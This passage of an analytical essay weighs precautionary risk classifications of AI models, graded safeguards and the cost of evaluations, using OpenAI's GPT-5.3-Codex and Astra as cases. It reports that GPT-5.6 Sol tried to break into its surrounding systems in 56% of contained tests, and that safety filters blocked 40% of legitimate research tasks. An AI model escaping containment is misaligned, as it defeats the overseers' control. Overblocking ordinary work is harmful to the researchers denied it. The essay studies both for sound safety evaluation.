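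The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent. The classification has also had a downside, since OpenAI has continued to treat later models as High in biology. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of LatchBio's legitimate tasks, which gives some idea of how much this caution may be hindering researchers, though LatchBio did not test ChatGPT agent.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

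In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, and it solved 80% of the scenarios in simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones.

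Irregular's results for the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were less alarming. The model solved 86% of the network-attack challenges but none in a harder test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not rule out High capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). A developer that wants people to understand its precautionary warnings should not present them as findings.

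The precaution seems to have caused most users little inconvenience. OpenAI sent requests that looked risky to a less capable model and expected this to affect a very small share of traffic (*Cyber Safety*). People who often did sensitive security work had to verify their identity to keep full access. No later test has shown whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous enough to need these measures. But OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since, so it gained some practice before a more capable model arrived.

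That model was Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the one above High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and continued testing.

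By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, used far fewer tokens and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

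This is the clearest case in which later evidence supported a precautionary classification. OpenAI ran and interpreted the tests itself, so the evidence isn't independent, but the company had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. The precaution delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also interrupt some legitimate work at launch, including tasks unrelated to security.

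### Graded safeguards

So far the developer has had two options, but safeguards come in many strengths. Suppose full safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage if the model is dangerous, as before. Lighter safeguards, such as monitoring and identity checks for the riskiest requests, cost $2 million and would prevent $600 million of that damage.

Light safeguards are better than none if p is above 0.33% ($2 million / $600 million). Moving from light to full safeguards costs another $18 million and prevents another $400 million in losses, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 4.5%. A developer who puts p at 3% should choose the light version. If the only options were full safeguards or none, the developer would choose full, because 3% is above the 2% trigger.

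OpenAI graded its restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex in this way. It let the model help freely with ordinary security questions, restricted riskier ones for people who hadn't verified their identity, and prohibited clearly harmful actions for everyone. Astra's most advanced cyber abilities went first to a small group of testers. For biology, SecureBio similarly proposes that models refuse the most dangerous questions from anyone, answer sensitive research questions only for verified researchers, and always answer harmless ones. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) outlines a three-tier system of identity checks for biological design tools, in which research institutions would vouch for their members.

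Identity checks could solve the problem Campbell and colleagues found, since a model has no good way to judge a stranger's claim to have permission. But they also disadvantage people who can't easily pass them. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher complains that such schemes favour selected institutions over ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere. That is only one person's experience, but a scheme that relies on well-known institutions will tend to have this effect.

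Better-targeted safeguards can lower C_over without weakening protection. During SecureBio's study, Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% with no effect on its answers to harmless ones. A lower C_over lowers the trigger, so a developer with well-targeted filters can justify acting on weaker evidence. Better targeting doesn't help once the weights are published, because the developer can no longer check who is using the model.

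### Paying for a larger evaluation

The developer can also test further before it decides. In the $20 million example, a 30% chance of crossing means a 70% chance that the $20 million spent on safeguards is wasted, which is an expected loss of $14 million. A test that was always right would prevent that loss, so it would be worth up to $14 million.

Real tests are imperfect, and a low trigger for safeguards leaves little room for error. Suppose a larger evaluation would flag 90% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones. If it clears this model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 30% to about 4.5%. That is still above the 2% trigger, so the developer should apply safeguards whatever the result and has no reason to buy the test for this decision. To change the decision, the test would have to flag at least 96% of dangerous models. If it flagged 98%, it would be worth about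 $6.7 million.

An evaluation is more likely to be that accurate if it matches the attacker's budget, although it still needs enough attempts to catch rare successes. If the attacker could spend $10 million, even a $100,000 run leaves two tenfold increases in spending unmeasured, and a clear result may not lower p enough.

A good test often costs little compared with its value. Epoch AI's extra attempts on the Erdős problems cost about $220,000. A realistic cyber test can cost more, because evaluators may have to buy information about unpublished flaws. The head of one testing company told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, still well below $6.7 million.

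Time is often scarcer than money. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of weeks, and share a rate-limited connection. A developer who wants a more accurate answer can give them longer access and higher limits, but a delay of several weeks may cost more than the test.

A larger evaluation also carries some risk, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI later built a simulation in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. An evaluator who gives a capable model more time, more tools and fewer restrictions therefore needs stronger containment from the start. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, and it reached a firmer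 conclusion 25 days later.
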